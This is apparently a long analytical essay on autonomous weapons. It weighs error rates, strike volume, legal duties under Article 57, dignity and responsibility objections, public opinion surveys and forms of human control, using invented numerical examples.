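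Simpson and Müller, whose slogan is "Regulate; don't ban", accept that a permissible weapon may sometimes kill the wrong people, just as engineers accept that a well-built bridge may collapse in an extraordinary flood. They require the weapon's risk of such errors to be lower than that of humans and as low as technology allows, so a weapon that only matched human performance would fail. They present these as necessary conditions, and a weapon could meet both and still be wrong to use for some other reason.

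### Could the law require it?

Trabucco and Heller, two legal scholars, argue in *Beyond the Ban* that the law of war will eventually oblige some attackers to use autonomous weapons. They cite Article 57 of the 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, which requires attackers to take "all feasible precautions" in choosing weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm to civilians. They conclude that states that possess an autonomous weapon "will be legally required" to choose it if it would comply with the law better than soldiers in a given situation.

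The duty they describe applies only to a state that already has the weapon, and only in situations where the weapon does better. It doesn't oblige anyone to build or buy one. "Feasible" also leaves room for military considerations, so a commander with ten such weapons and fifty missions could presumably save them for the hardest ones.

The clause that Trabucco and Heller quote also concerns incidental harm, which usually means harm to people near a lawful target. Wrongful strikes fall more naturally under another part of Article 57, which requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Sari (2026), who examines this duty in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that target selection has several stages, in which staff use operational and legal criteria to narrow a pool of candidates, so even a genuinely autonomous weapon doesn't fully automate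 it. If so, the duty to verify could oblige an army to use better recognition software, but the staff who choose the area, time and type of target would still have to make their own checks.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) draws a different conclusion from the law. It wants new binding rules that prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others, because their users can't determine in advance who or what the weapons will strike.

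A defender could answer that a doctor doesn't know which patient will react badly to a drug either. Simpson and Müller use the example of an antimalarial drug that may cause hallucinations. Doctors can judge whether the drug is acceptably safe from the rate of hallucinations among thousands of patients, but not from a single case. A commander might likewise know a weapon's error rate without knowing whom it will hit. This answer works if the rate was measured in conditions like those of the attack. A drug will probably affect patients in the next town much as it affected earlier patients, but a weapon tested in the desert may do far worse in a city.

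Trabucco and Heller admit that nobody has systematically compared how well soldiers and machines comply with the law. They propose breaking each decision into tasks and estimating how well soldiers and machines do each task now and could do it later. Suppose an attacker sees a civilian truck loaded with building supplies. The soldier or machine has to recognise that it is a vehicle, that it is a truck and not a tank, that it is civilian, and that it is carrying supplies and not ammunition. A machine might be better at the first two tasks and worse at the last.

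Until someone has done this work, the supposed duty has little practical effect. The treaty also doesn't bind every army likely to have the weapons first. The United States has signed but not ratified it, although *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, an article that supports Arkin's approach, notes that the country has promised to follow nearly all of the provisions.

### What waiting costs

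Calculating the harm from delay requires knowing the weapon's error rate. Suppose the army knows only that the rate is either 6% or 14%, and that a one-year trial would show which. If the rate is 6%, the year's delay leads to 40 wrongful strikes that the weapon would have prevented. But if it is 14% and the army skips the trial, the weapon makes 40 more wrongful strikes a year than the crews would have, which adds up to 120 if the army takes three years to notice.

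The trial is then worth running unless the army is more than 75% sure that it has the good weapon. If it would notice a mistake within a year, it could skip the trial when only 50% sure. Armies have tended to learn slowly who died in their strikes, which is a reason to test first.

Arkin himself supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards, and says he is "not averse" to an outright ban if international society wants one. In a chapter for the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA, 2017), he wrote that robots able to follow ethical rules in battle were probably "a decade or two away". People leave out most of his conditions when they quote him as saying that armies must deploy these weapons now.

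### What if the army strikes more often?

Civilian deaths depend as much on the number of strikes as on the error rate, which is the share of strikes that are mistakes. In the following invented example, the machine makes half as many mistakes per strike as the crews do.

| | Strikes | Error rate | Wrongful strikes | Real targets hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crews | 100 | 10% | 10 | 90 |
| Machine, same pace | 100 | 5% | 5 | 95 |
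| Machine, double the pace | 200 | 5% | 10 | 190 |
| Machine, triple the pace | 300 | 5% | 15 | 285 |

At triple the pace, the more accurate machine makes 50% more wrongful strikes. The break-even point comes from dividing one error rate by the other:

Break-even rise in strikes = human error rate ÷ machine error rate

Here the limit is 10 ÷ 5 = 2, so the army can double its strikes before it loses the benefit. With the earlier rates of 10% and 6%, the limit is about 1.67 times the original number of strikes, so an army that went from 1,000 strikes a year to 1,700 would kill more people by mistake than before.

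The error rate may also rise with the pace. Armies usually start with the targets they are surest of. A machine that got 2% of its first 100 strikes wrong and 6.5% of the next 200 would still average 5%, but 13 of its 15 wrongful strikes would be among the extra 200.

The law would do little to stop an army from harming more civilians by attacking more often. Each attack has to satisfy the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, but there is no general limit on the number of attacks. An army could take every feasible precaution in each of 300 attacks and still harm more civilians in total than it did before.

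Simpson and Müller's argument handles the problem better than a simple comparison of error rates because it compares the risk to civilians from all of the force's operations without the weapon (r₁) and with it (r₂). If tripling the number of strikes raises that risk, r₂ exceeds r₁, and they would not permit the weapon, however accurate it is per strike.

### Does automation really lead to more strikes?

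Armed forces would probably use such a machine to fight on a larger scale, since that is one of the reasons for buying it. Arkin's UN chapter lists "force multiplication" first among the motives for military robots, meaning that fewer soldiers can do the same work, followed by fighting over larger areas. Deptula wants large numbers of cheap uncrewed aircraft to make up for the shrinking American fleet.

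The best evidence on whether software leads to more strikes comes from programs that help people choose targets. Maven could reportedly process five times as many targets a day after the Pentagon added language models, and Lavender reportedly listed tens of thousands of men. These figures measure how many targets an army could propose, not how many it would have struck without the software. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of similar forces with and without the software that shows how many more strikes it caused.

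Automation can also reduce the number of weapons an army uses per target. Ukrainian units with automatic guidance often need far fewer drones for each target, so an army could launch fewer drones while attacking more targets. The number of targets matters more for wrongful strikes.

In Gaza and Iran, people still approved the targets, so the volume objection applies to decision-support software as well as autonomous weapons. Removing human approval could make the problem worse, because even a reviewer who catches no mistakes takes time, which limits how many strikes an army can carry out in a day. A commander could set such a limit directly, but a commander who is short of time has a reason not to.

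### Would wars start more easily?

A government may be more willing to start a war if its own soldiers won't die in it. Simpson and Müller call this the threshold objection and consider it serious, but they offer no data. Arkin mentions it and says he has answered it elsewhere. Deptula argues the opposite, that a large fleet of autonomous aircraft would deter attacks and so prevent wars. He gives no data either, and he concedes that the weapons could lead to an arms race or make crises less stable.

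The closest precedent is the remotely piloted drone, which the United States used for years in Pakistan, where it wasn't openly fighting a ground war. Without drones, it might have done less, or sent cruise missiles or special forces instead. The case shows that uncrewed weapons suit undeclared campaigns, but it doesn't show how many such campaigns happened because of them.

The humanitarian case for autonomous weapons would be much weaker if they caused extra wars than if they only caused extra strikes. A weapon that halved wrongful strikes in each war but doubled the number of similar wars would leave total wrongful strikes unchanged and double all other war deaths. The dam comparison would also fail, because it assumes that the valley would have flooded anyway, whereas civilians in a war that the weapons made possible would otherwise have been at peace.

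### Missed targets also cost lives

The strongest reply to the volume objection is that the extra strikes can also save civilians. At triple the pace, the machine in the table makes 5 more wrongful strikes than the crews but hits 195 more real targets, or 39 for each extra mistake. If destroying 39 rocket launchers saves more civilians than one wrongful strike kills, which seems likely when the launchers are firing on a city, the faster machine saves lives overall. Deptula makes a more general version of this argument, questioning the morality of restricting an army to avoid possible civilian deaths while its enemy is certain to go on killing civilians. He also expects the side that completes the kill chain faster to end the war sooner, with fewer deaths on both sides.

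The strength of this reply depends on what the extra targets are and who benefits from striking them. Striking 39 junior militants at home, as the Israeli officers described, might save very few people. If the launchers threaten one country's civilians and the wrongful strikes kill another's, the trade resembles Lenman's policy that makes a million people less safe for the sake of the rest. Simpson and Müller count only the risk to civilians on the side under attack, so by their rule this gain wouldn't justify the weapon. The reply is much stronger where the targets threaten the people living around them, as Islamic State fighters did in Mosul, because the civilians at risk from the extra strikes could also gain from them.

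Deptula's prediction of shorter wars has little support. The war in Ukraine is more automated than any before it, and both sides have sped up their kill chains, but it has not ended quickly. A faster kill chain probably shortens a war only when the other side can't match its speed.

### Removing people, or adding machines?

Much of the humanitarian case for autonomous weapons doesn't require removing people from the decision. The main advantage Arkin cites is that a machine needn't shoot early to save itself. A remotely piloted vehicle also has nobody on board, so its operator can wait as long as an autonomous weapon can. Autonomy still adds something, because the operator may be tired or angry and jamming may cut the link, but it adds less than a comparison between a robot and a frightened soldier suggests.

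An army that wants the fewest wrongful strikes has a third option: use the machine and keep a person to check it. Suppose the machine proposes 1,000 targets a year and gets 60 wrong. A reviewer stops half of the mistakes but also rejects a tenth of the real targets, leaving 30 wrongful strikes and 846 hits on real targets. Adopting the machine prevented 40 wrongful strikes a year, and removing the reviewer would add 30. Simpson and Müller require the risk to be as low as technology allows, and on these numbers their rule would seem to favour keeping the reviewer. This assumes that the reviewer does catch mistakes.

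Most advocates of these weapons don't call for removing people entirely. Arkin wants machines to work in narrow situations as "adjuncts to human warfighters". His safeguard software, the "ethical governor", permits an attack only if the attack breaks none of the programmed rules and a human commander's order requires it. Deptula says designers can build in the appropriate level of human oversight. Wittes thinks the law might require people to stay on the loop in some situations and off it in others.

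*In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* claims that a drone built to Arkin's design would not have fired on the hospital in Kunduz, because its rules would have included the coordinates of protected sites. That is right if someone had loaded the coordinates, but the American crew took off without them, and a drone launched in the same hurry might have lacked them too. If the coordinates had been loaded, the same check could have worked on the crewed aircraft.

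Wood accepts all the advocates' claims about what the machines can do, but argues that a robot that aims better than any sniper and can safely move closer to an armed man would have little need to kill him. The law of war forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, so the better the machine is, the harder it is to justify making it lethal. This is a good challenge to the most extravagant predictions, but it has much less force against the weapon with a 6% error rate, which is only somewhat better than a crew. It's also hard to see how a drone that destroys its target by exploding could merely disable a soldier.

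The case for removing people is strongest when they can't make a useful decision in time, as when a missile is seconds away from a ship. Requiring approval then could get the crew killed and would rarely protect a civilian. The case is weaker for a planned strike on a building, where an analyst can take ten minutes to look at a new photograph first.

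## Can it be wrong to let a machine decide even if it makes fewer mistakes?

The humanitarian case for autonomous weapons is that they would wrongly kill fewer people than soldiers would on the same missions. Many philosophers, lawyers and campaigners would object to using them even if that were true, because they think a machine shouldn't decide to kill a person, however well it performs.

In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer (2019) advise supporters of a ban to put this objection first. Arguments about mistakes get weaker as software improves, and they imply that machines may kill any number of enemy soldiers as long as civilians are safe. An objection of principle avoids both problems, but if the machine does make fewer mistakes, some people will die because an army refused to use it.

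### What does an army owe the person it kills?

The philosopher Peter Asaro, who helped found a group that campaigns for limits on military robots, argued in 2012 that deciding to kill someone is like judging a court case. A defendant has a right to a human judge, who can weigh conflicting accounts and ask whether a rule fits the case. Asaro thought no level of performance would justify giving that job to a computer. By the same reasoning, an army may take a life only after a person has considered the matter and decided, and software that recognised targets better than soldiers did should advise them rather than decide for them.

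Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, based his objection on human dignity. He reported on autonomous weapons in 2013 as the United Nations' expert on unlawful killings, and Heyns (2017) calls killing by such weapons "death by algorithm". He wrote that a machine "cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision" to use force, even if it is more accurate than people (quoted in Heller, 2023, *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*). The ICRC blog post *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) explains that some writers connect this idea with Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody should treat a human being as a mere object.

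Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, gave a more cautious version in 2016. He started from Thomas Nagel's view that a soldier must treat even an enemy as a person, and asked whether that is possible when nobody decides if this particular enemy lives. Sparrow admitted that it might be, since an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates doesn't know who is there either. He therefore argued that whether an act is disrespectful depends partly on what people generally take it to mean. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead man no pain, but it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses. Sparrow thought most people saw sending a robot to kill as similarly disrespectful.

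The obvious reply is that ordinary war shows no more respect. A gunner may fire a shell at someone 20 kilometres away and never learn who it was. A frightened soldier who shoots at a car near a checkpoint isn't reflecting on the value of the driver's life. Several people approved the strike on the school at Minab, and it is hard to see how their approval showed the children any respect. Sharkey (2018), who studies the ethics of robots, concludes that autonomous weapons can violate dignity in several ways but that other weapons do too, and advises critics not to rely on dignity alone. *Human Dignity and Autonomous Robotics* suggests that a precise weapon that kills at once might be better for dignity than one that leaves people to die slowly.

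This reply shows that critics should object to more than robots, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about robots. As Sparrow noted, comparing autonomous weapons with landmines may make people less comfortable with landmines.

The preferences of the people at risk are harder for critics to dismiss. Suppose a woman lives in a town that an army is going to attack, and she can choose between crews that strike the wrong target 10% of the time and a machine that does so 6% of the time. She would probably choose the machine. If dignity is about treating her as a person, her view of how she should be treated should count for a lot. Sparrow answered that such a choice is coerced, since she did nothing to deserve either threat. He is right that her preference doesn't give the army permission to attack the town. But if the army is going to attack anyway, ignoring her preference for the sake of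 her dignity seems perverse.

Her preference supports using the machine only where civilians are concerned, though. An enemy soldier has no reason to want a more accurate weapon, because it is more likely to kill him. Rosert and Sauer are right that arguments about mistakes don't apply to him, and only the comparison with shells and frightened soldiers does.

Dignity is also hard to use as a test. Lim (2019) points out that simply asserting that these weapons threaten dignity assumes what critics need to prove. They must identify a morally relevant difference between people and machines, and Lim argues that the capacity for emotion can't be it. A soldier numbed by a year of fighting, for example, is still a human decision-maker. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) adds that the violation would often be invisible, and that China's written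 submissions to the UN expert group included nearly all the usual objections but not this one. A wrong can be real without being visible or universally recognised, but these points are good reasons to doubt that dignity alone could support a worldwide ban.

### Killing for the right reasons

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that even if a machine chose its targets as well as a good soldier, its decisions would be deficient in at least one respect, because a machine doesn't act for reasons and so can't kill for the right ones. Imagine a soldier who joins the army because he hates an ethnic group and wants to kill its members, but who shoots only at lawful targets. Most people would object to sending him even if he never broke a rule, which suggests that a killer's reasons matter as well as his results. The argument leaves open whether saving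 lives could make up for the deficiency.

Heller replies that this treats the weapon too much like a person. He argues that the people who determine what it will attack make the decision to kill, and the weapon only carries out the targeting rules it was given. If a commander sends autonomous weapons against tanks that are shelling a village, his reason for killing the crews is to protect the village, just as it would be if he sent soldiers with anti-tank missiles.

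Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, doubt that programming a weapon in advance is the same as deciding in the moment, since nobody can know exactly what the weapon will do. Heller had cited older weapons and practices that also kill without anyone choosing an individual, such as the CAPTOR, a mine that releases a torpedo when it detects a submarine, and "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers shoot into a place where enemies may be hiding. Schwarz and Renic answer that the new weapons would choose from a much broader range of targets with much more autonomy. They add that a soldier who fires into a line of trees still understands what it means to kill someone there.

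Heller's reply works better for some tasks than for others. If a commander sends a weapon to destroy any tank of a certain model in a certain desert, the weapon has little left to classify, so the commander's reason covers nearly everything it does. A weapon sent to kill any fighter in a town has to classify people, such as whether a man with a shovel is digging a trench or a grave. If it kills a gravedigger by mistake, the commander's reason for stopping fighters doesn't cover that killing.

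A person who approves strikes too quickly may not have much of a reason for them either. Schwarz and Renic quote a 2024 Bloomberg article about an operator who could approve as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, or one every 45 seconds. At that speed, the operator may approve a strike mainly because the software suggested it.

### Would a machine show mercy?

Shany raises the related objection that strict obedience to the law may conflict with its humanitarian spirit, whether or not machines make more mistakes than people. The law allows a soldier to shoot an enemy who is asleep or washing in a river. Soldiers have sometimes refused to do so, but a machine that applied the rules exactly would fire.

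Heller thinks compassion is irrelevant to whether a soldier obeys the law, and that anger and stress do more harm in war than compassion does good. Compassion can also backfire, for instance if the man by the river is spared and kills somebody the next day. Soldiers may find it easier to pity enemies who look like them. Heller's point about anger and stress is plausible, but nobody seems to have tracked how often soldiers show mercy or what happens afterwards.

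Engineers could program a weapon not to attack sleeping soldiers. That would save some lives, and it would matter little to the survivors whether a soldier's pity or a line of code had saved them. But a program couldn't make an exception that nobody had thought of beforehand, such as sparing a soldier who has stopped to carry a child out of the road.

### Who answers for a mistake nobody foresaw?

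Sparrow's best-known argument against these weapons, from 2007, was about blame. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly surrendered, and asked who would be responsible. The programmers may have warned the army that the machine would sometimes act unpredictably. The commander didn't order that attack and couldn't have known it would happen. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow thought a war is just only if somebody can fairly be blamed for wrongful deaths, so he concluded that using such a weapon would be wrong. Philosophers now call this supposed absence of anyone to blame a responsibility gap.

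A commander can still be responsible for a mistake he didn't specifically foresee. If he sends a weapon with a 6% error rate on 1,000 strikes, he has accepted about 60 wrongful ones. He may have to explain why he accepted them, and why he didn't use the weapon somewhere with fewer civilians. His responsibility may even be clearer than it would be with human crews, because armies rarely measure their error rates. Heller likewise argues that critics overstate the accountability gap, and that criminal responsibility works in much the same way for soldiers and autonomous weapons.

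But the commander can be answerable for those deaths without being to blame for them. If his crews would have made 100 wrongful strikes, he chose the option that killed fewer people by mistake. He owes the victims' families an explanation and probably compensation, but it would be odd to punish him for the machine's 60 wrongful strikes.

Rare failures make the question harder. Suppose engineers run 10,000 realistic trials in which the weapon makes mistakes at its usual rate of 6% but never attacks a large group of civilians. During the war, some refugees shelter from the sun under a reflective sheet. The sheet makes them look like a radar vehicle to the weapon's sensors, which nobody had foreseen, and the weapon kills 40 of them.

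Statisticians have a rule of thumb for events that haven't happened yet:

Highest plausible rate = 3 ÷ number of trials without the event

After 10,000 trials without a disaster, the rule gives an upper limit, at 95% confidence, of three disasters in every 10,000 strikes. At 1,000 strikes a year, the annual chance of at least one disaster could be as high as 26%. A commander who understood the test knew that a disaster of some unknown kind might happen, and he is responsible for taking that risk.

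The rule works only if the trials resemble the war, and these trials included no reflective sheets. A commander who sent the weapon somewhere very different from the test area, without further checks, deserves blame. But if the engineers had tested it in every setting a careful person would have thought of, and the commander had used it only in those settings, nobody would be to blame for the refugees' deaths, and there would be a real responsibility gap.

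A weapon isn't necessarily wrong to use because nobody can be blamed for its mistakes. Careful people also kill by mistake, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody over the Kabul strike of 2021. If a just war required somebody to blame for every wrongful death, armies couldn't fight just wars with human crews either. Sparrow's argument is more convincing as a warning about incentives. A commander who expects blame for his crew's mistakes but not for a machine's might use the machine carelessly, which would raise its error rate.

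### Do critics idealise the soldier?

Heller's broader complaint is that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier. Schwarz and Renic answer sharply that they know of no critic whose case depends on people in war being good, or even mostly good. They object because a machine can't understand human situations or the value of a life, however badly soldiers behave. In their view, the law of war was made by flawed people for other flawed people.

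Schwarz and Renic also accuse Heller of idealising the machine. His evidence that computers can recognise objects as well as people can included a figure of 94.78% from a company's publicity. A claim of nearly 95% certainty in recognising weapons came from a promotional video for a product designed for places such as shopping malls and hotels. They add that computers are particularly bad at recognising violent behaviour, partly because there are too few recordings to train them on.

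Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, accepts that companies' claims deserve scepticism but says his argument never required a perfect machine. He argues that an army may use an autonomous weapon in a particular situation only if the weapon would follow the law at least as well as soldiers would there, and that the state that wants to use it must prove this. He thinks machines may soon meet this standard in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in cities.

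In 2023 Heller wrote that it was "only a matter of time" before machines obeyed the law better than soldiers ever would. By 2025 he was calling this possible but not certain. The later claim is much easier to defend, and Schwarz and Renic deserve some credit for the change.

Heller is more convincing when he says that many objections to machines also apply to people. Critics say that nobody can test a weapon in every situation where it might be used, but armies can't train soldiers for every situation either. Training also can't reproduce the fear of death, which a machine doesn't feel. But Heller oversimplifies the law when he describes it as simple rules about visible things, such as uniforms and raised hands. The law protects badly wounded soldiers, for instance, even if they make no gesture. Heller himself accepts that some cases need human judgement, such as two boys playing with toy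 guns.

Some of the disagreement arises because Schwarz and Renic make two different claims. They say that machines must not have the power to kill because machines don't understand what killing means. They also say that autonomous weapons will probably make war more violent. Heller asks how the first claim is supposed to support the second. If they object to the violence, they should change their minds when a machine proves less violent than soldiers. If they object on principle, they have to accept that more civilians may die, and Heller asks whether the difference between human and machine errors would "matter to a dead civilian".

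Schwarz and Renic can fairly reply that nobody has measured how many civilians either policy would kill, and that Heller assumes this is easy to measure. But they don't say what they would think if somebody measured it.

### What is a human decision worth in lives?

An imaginary army carries out 10,000 strikes a year. A person approves each strike, and 12% hit the wrong target. For simplicity, each strike on a wrong target kills one civilian. The army could instead let a machine decide without human approval, and there are three possible machines.

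| | Machine A | Machine B | Machine C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful deaths with human approval | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Wrongful deaths without it | 1,199 | 1,160 | 200 |
| Extra deaths a year from keeping approval | 1 | 40 | 1,000 |
| Strikes for each extra death | 10,000 | 250 | 10 |
| Absolute view | keep approval | keep approval | keep approval |
| View that gives way above one extra death per 100 strikes | keep approval | keep approval | drop approval |
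| View that counts only lives | drop approval | drop approval | drop approval |

People who hold an absolute view would keep human approval regardless of the consequences. Asaro comes close to this, since he wanted a person to review even a machine that had proved more accurate. The view gets some support from the common belief that a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with his organs, even though more people die as a result.

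The comparison with the surgeon doesn't quite fit, because the surgeon refuses to kill one patient and a disease kills the other five, but the army kills people under either policy. If it keeps human approval when it could use machine C, it kills 1,000 more civilians itself. A defender of the absolute view could answer that the army should make fewer strikes, or none. That may be right in a war of choice, but it is less convincing if the strikes stop rockets from hitting a city.

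Many critics would probably drop their objection if enough lives were at stake. Heller describes Sparrow as a "soft" deontologist, meaning that he objects on principle but would change his mind if machines obeyed the law well enough. These critics would keep human approval if the only alternative were machine A, but not if it were machine C. They have to say at what point they would change their minds, and any exact figure will look arbitrary. That doesn't defeat their view, because the proportionality rule sets no exact figure either.

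How they count the extra deaths matters, though. Suppose they would drop human approval once it led to 1,000 extra deaths a year. An army using machine B in a war 25 times as large would reach that total and have to drop human approval, while the smaller army kept it, although the choice about each strike was the same. Counting extra deaths per strike avoids this problem, and it fits the idea that the army owes something to each person it targets. With machine B, keeping human approval would lead to one extra civilian death for every 250 human decisions. With machine C, it would lead to one for every ten, and in most of those ten cases the army would kill the person it had considered anyway. A reasonable person might accept one extra death in 250 decisions, but it is hard to see how human approval could be worth one in ten.

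Heller thinks armies should do whatever leads to the fewest civilian deaths and the least unnecessary suffering among soldiers. In the table, this means dropping human approval even for machine A, to save one life in 10,000 strikes. Nobody could detect so small an advantage, and even machine B's would be hard to detect. If the army spent one year with human approval and one without it, machine B would look worse than the current system by chance about 19% of the time. Someone who counts only lives can therefore still have good reasons to keep human approval when the machine's advantage is small, such as the risk that the tests were wrong or that the army would strike more often.

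Error rates also leave out refusals. In 1968 American soldiers murdered hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, and Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, landed to protect some of the survivors. A machine following the same commanders' orders wouldn't have stepped in. If human approval prevented one massacre of 500 people, the lives saved would outweigh more than twelve years of the 40 extra deaths a year in the table. Nobody knows how often people prevent such massacres, or how often machines would prevent them by being less cruel.

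Lenman's example of a policy that lowers the total by putting a minority at greater risk also counts against looking only at lives. Using Machine B would be plainly unjust if its 1,160 mistakes fell almost entirely on one ethnic group because the engineers had trained it on pictures of fighters from that group. This makes the middle view easier to accept, even though that view has no exact threshold. It isn't an argument for keeping people in charge, since soldiers can be prejudiced too.

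### What the public thinks

Public opinion matters here partly for a legal reason. Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015) explains that the Martens Clause, from an 1899 treaty, calls for nations to judge warfare by the "public conscience". If most people found autonomous weapons abhorrent, campaigners could cite the clause against these weapons.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the largest recent survey. In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos questioned 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from searching satellite images for supply routes to an AI-controlled defence system that finds and destroys enemy units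 without human intervention.

The system that killed without human intervention got the lowest average rating in every country, but only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89, was that average below 4, the midpoint of the scale from 1 to 7. (Jungherr and colleagues give the midpoint as 3.5 in one passage, which can't be right.) In the other eight countries, the average rating leaned slightly towards calling even this system appropriate. These results don't suggest worldwide revulsion, though an average can hide a large minority who strongly object.

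This matters most for Sparrow's 2016 argument, which relied on a widely shared feeling that sending a robot to kill is disrespectful. If people don't feel that way, or stop doing so, his argument loses much of its support. Asaro's argument is unaffected, because he thinks the right to a human decision doesn't depend on how many people believe in it.

Jungherr and colleagues also asked respondents whether they opposed lethal autonomy on principle, for example whether they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Those who did were less willing to accept the fully autonomous system, but this view did little to predict their attitudes to military AI as a whole. The link between believing that AI benefits society and supporting the autonomous system was about four times as strong as the link between principled opposition and rejecting it. People who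 were more willing to use military force also supported military AI more. Oddly, so did people who saw greater risks in AI. The researchers suggest that these people may regard AI as too powerful to leave to rivals, though the survey can't confirm this.

If opinions about letting machines kill depend so heavily on opinions about AI in general, they may change because people like or dislike a chatbot. That makes these opinions a weak guide to what an army owes the people it attacks. The survey also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where many people have more direct experience of these weapons.

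The questions also didn't mention mistakes. The system in the survey destroyed "enemy units", so respondents may have assumed that it always picked the right target, and nobody told them how many more or fewer civilians it would kill than soldiers would. We can't tell from their answers whether they would keep human approval if it led to 1, 40 or 1,000 more deaths a year. A new survey could ask people about those numbers, including some who live where the strikes happen. Even then, a majority could be wrong about what is owed to the minority who would die.

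## What forms of human control are possible, and what do the rules require?

An army can keep people in control of lethal force in several ways. People can approve each strike, or watch the weapon and stop it if something goes wrong. They can test the weapon, limit where and when it works, and then let it operate unsupervised. Or they can make every decision themselves and use software only to block or question strikes that look mistaken.

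In the earlier example, the army's crews got 10% of 1,000 strikes wrong, and its machine would get 6% wrong. That army could try all of these checks. The table uses invented figures for how well each one works.

| Arrangement | Wrongful strikes | Real targets hit | Speed | Who answers for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crews alone | 100 | 900 | Minutes or hours | The crew and its commander |
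| Machine alone | 60 | 940 | Seconds | The commander who activated it |
| Machine proposes, a person approves each strike | 30 | 846 | Minutes or hours | The approver, and whoever set the pace |
| Machine strikes, a person can stop it | 54 | 931 | Seconds | The commander, and the supervisor if there was time to act |
| People certify the machine and limit its use beforehand | 12 | 588 | Seconds, after long preparation | The testers, and the commander who set the limits |
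| A person decides, software can block | 40 | 855 | Minutes or hours | The person who decided |

The approver stops 50% of the machine's mistakes and rejects 10% of the real targets. The supervisor has less time, and stops 10% of the mistakes and 1% of the sound strikes. The limits restrict the machine to 600 missions in open country, where it errs 2% of the time, and exclude it from 400 harder missions, where it would err 12% of the time. The blocking software stops 60% of the crews' mistakes and 5% of their sound strikes.

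Different guesses would change the order. If the approver accepted 96% of the machine's proposals, right or wrong, wrongful strikes would rise from 30 to about 58, almost as many as the machine would make alone.

### Supervising a weapon, or limiting it in advance

Approval and supervision differ most when the person does nothing, because a supervised weapon will still fire but one that needs approval will not.

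Supervision therefore works only if the person can notice a mistake and act before impact. Suppose a supervisor needs 20 seconds to check an attack, and each drone begins its attack 30 seconds before it hits. The supervisor can check every attack by a single drone. With twenty drones in the air, two may begin their attacks at the same time, and the supervisor can check only one of them before impact. The army might blame the supervisor for the other, which would be unfair.

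Limits set before a weapon is used don't depend on anyone's reaction time. *Target profiles* (2020), by the British weapons-law campaign group Article 36, proposes regulating a weapon's target profile, the set of conditions under which it applies force. A commander can predict fairly well what a weapon will attack if its profile is narrow, such as the radar signal of one missile launcher, but not if it is broad, such as "truck".

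Time and place matter as well. Imagine a weapon that hunts launchers along a road and mistakes 1% of civilian trucks for one. The chance of at least one mistaken attack is:

Chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is the chance of mistaking one truck and n is the number of trucks that pass. If 30 trucks an hour use the road, 10 will pass in twenty minutes, and the chance of a mistaken attack is about 10%. Over two and a half hours, 75 trucks will pass and the chance is 53%. On a quieter road with three trucks an hour, it is only about 7% for the same two and a half hours. (This assumes that no real launcher turns up first and that the mistakes are independent.)

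Other people can later examine a commander's choice of road and hours. But he has to choose without seeing the truck, and he needs to know roughly how many trucks to expect. In the table, the limits also lead to 352 fewer hits on real targets than the machine would achieve without them, though crews could still attack some of those targets.

### Software that can block but not fire

Software that can block a person's strikes could achieve much of the gain in accuracy. In the town of 10,000 people, an independent reviewer who checked the machine's list left 155 combatants and 3 civilians on it. The result is the same if the person chooses first and the software blocks a strike on anyone it doesn't also classify as a combatant, because both arrangements require a person and a machine to agree. If the two make unrelated mistakes, the army misses 5 more combatants than it would with the person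 alone and spares 95 more civilians.

In practice, though, it matters whether the person or the software picks the target first. A person reviewing a machine's list of targets may defer to it, as volunteers did in experiments. If the person chooses a target before seeing the software's output, that output can only lead them to drop it.

The choice also stays with a person in a fuller sense, because nobody is killed unless a human has first looked at the evidence and concluded that they are a lawful target. This is close to what Asaro asked for.

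This arrangement finds 39 fewer of the town's combatants than the machine alone, which would have found 194. In the 1,000-strike army, the block leaves 20 fewer wrongful strikes than the machine alone but 85 fewer hits on real targets, or about four missed targets for each wrongful strike avoided. The arrangement has fewer wrongful strikes than the machine alone only if the software catches more than 40% of the crews' mistakes. It also takes much more labour, because people have to search the whole town rather than just a list of 488 names.

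An army could instead have the software warn the crew about a strike but let them go ahead anyway. Suppose crews call off the strike after two-thirds of correct warnings and a third of false ones. They would make 60 wrongful strikes and hit 885 real targets, compared with 40 and 855 if the software blocked every strike it flagged.

Warnings also become less reliable as crews make fewer errors. When 10% of the crews' choices are wrong, the software raises 105 warnings a year, and 60 of them are correct. If 1% of the choices were wrong, the same software would raise about 56 warnings, and only 6 would be correct. Crews would probably learn to ignore them. Simple checks against a no-strike list or a recent photograph should cause fewer false alarms than a program meant to identify combatants.

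Blocking also fails if the person and the software rely on the same faulty record. It may fail if crews grow careless because they expect the software to catch their mistakes. Nobody appears to have tested that in a targeting unit.

### What makes approval more than a formality

A reviewer needs enough time to look at the evidence. A strike that nobody has reviewed in time should lapse, because if it goes ahead by default, the reviewer is only a supervisor.

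The reviewer also needs information that didn't come from the machine. For a building this might be a new satellite picture. For a person it might be the original intercept, along with what the analyst who translated it thought of the source. A summary written by the software that chose the target isn't enough, because it will probably leave out whatever the software missed.

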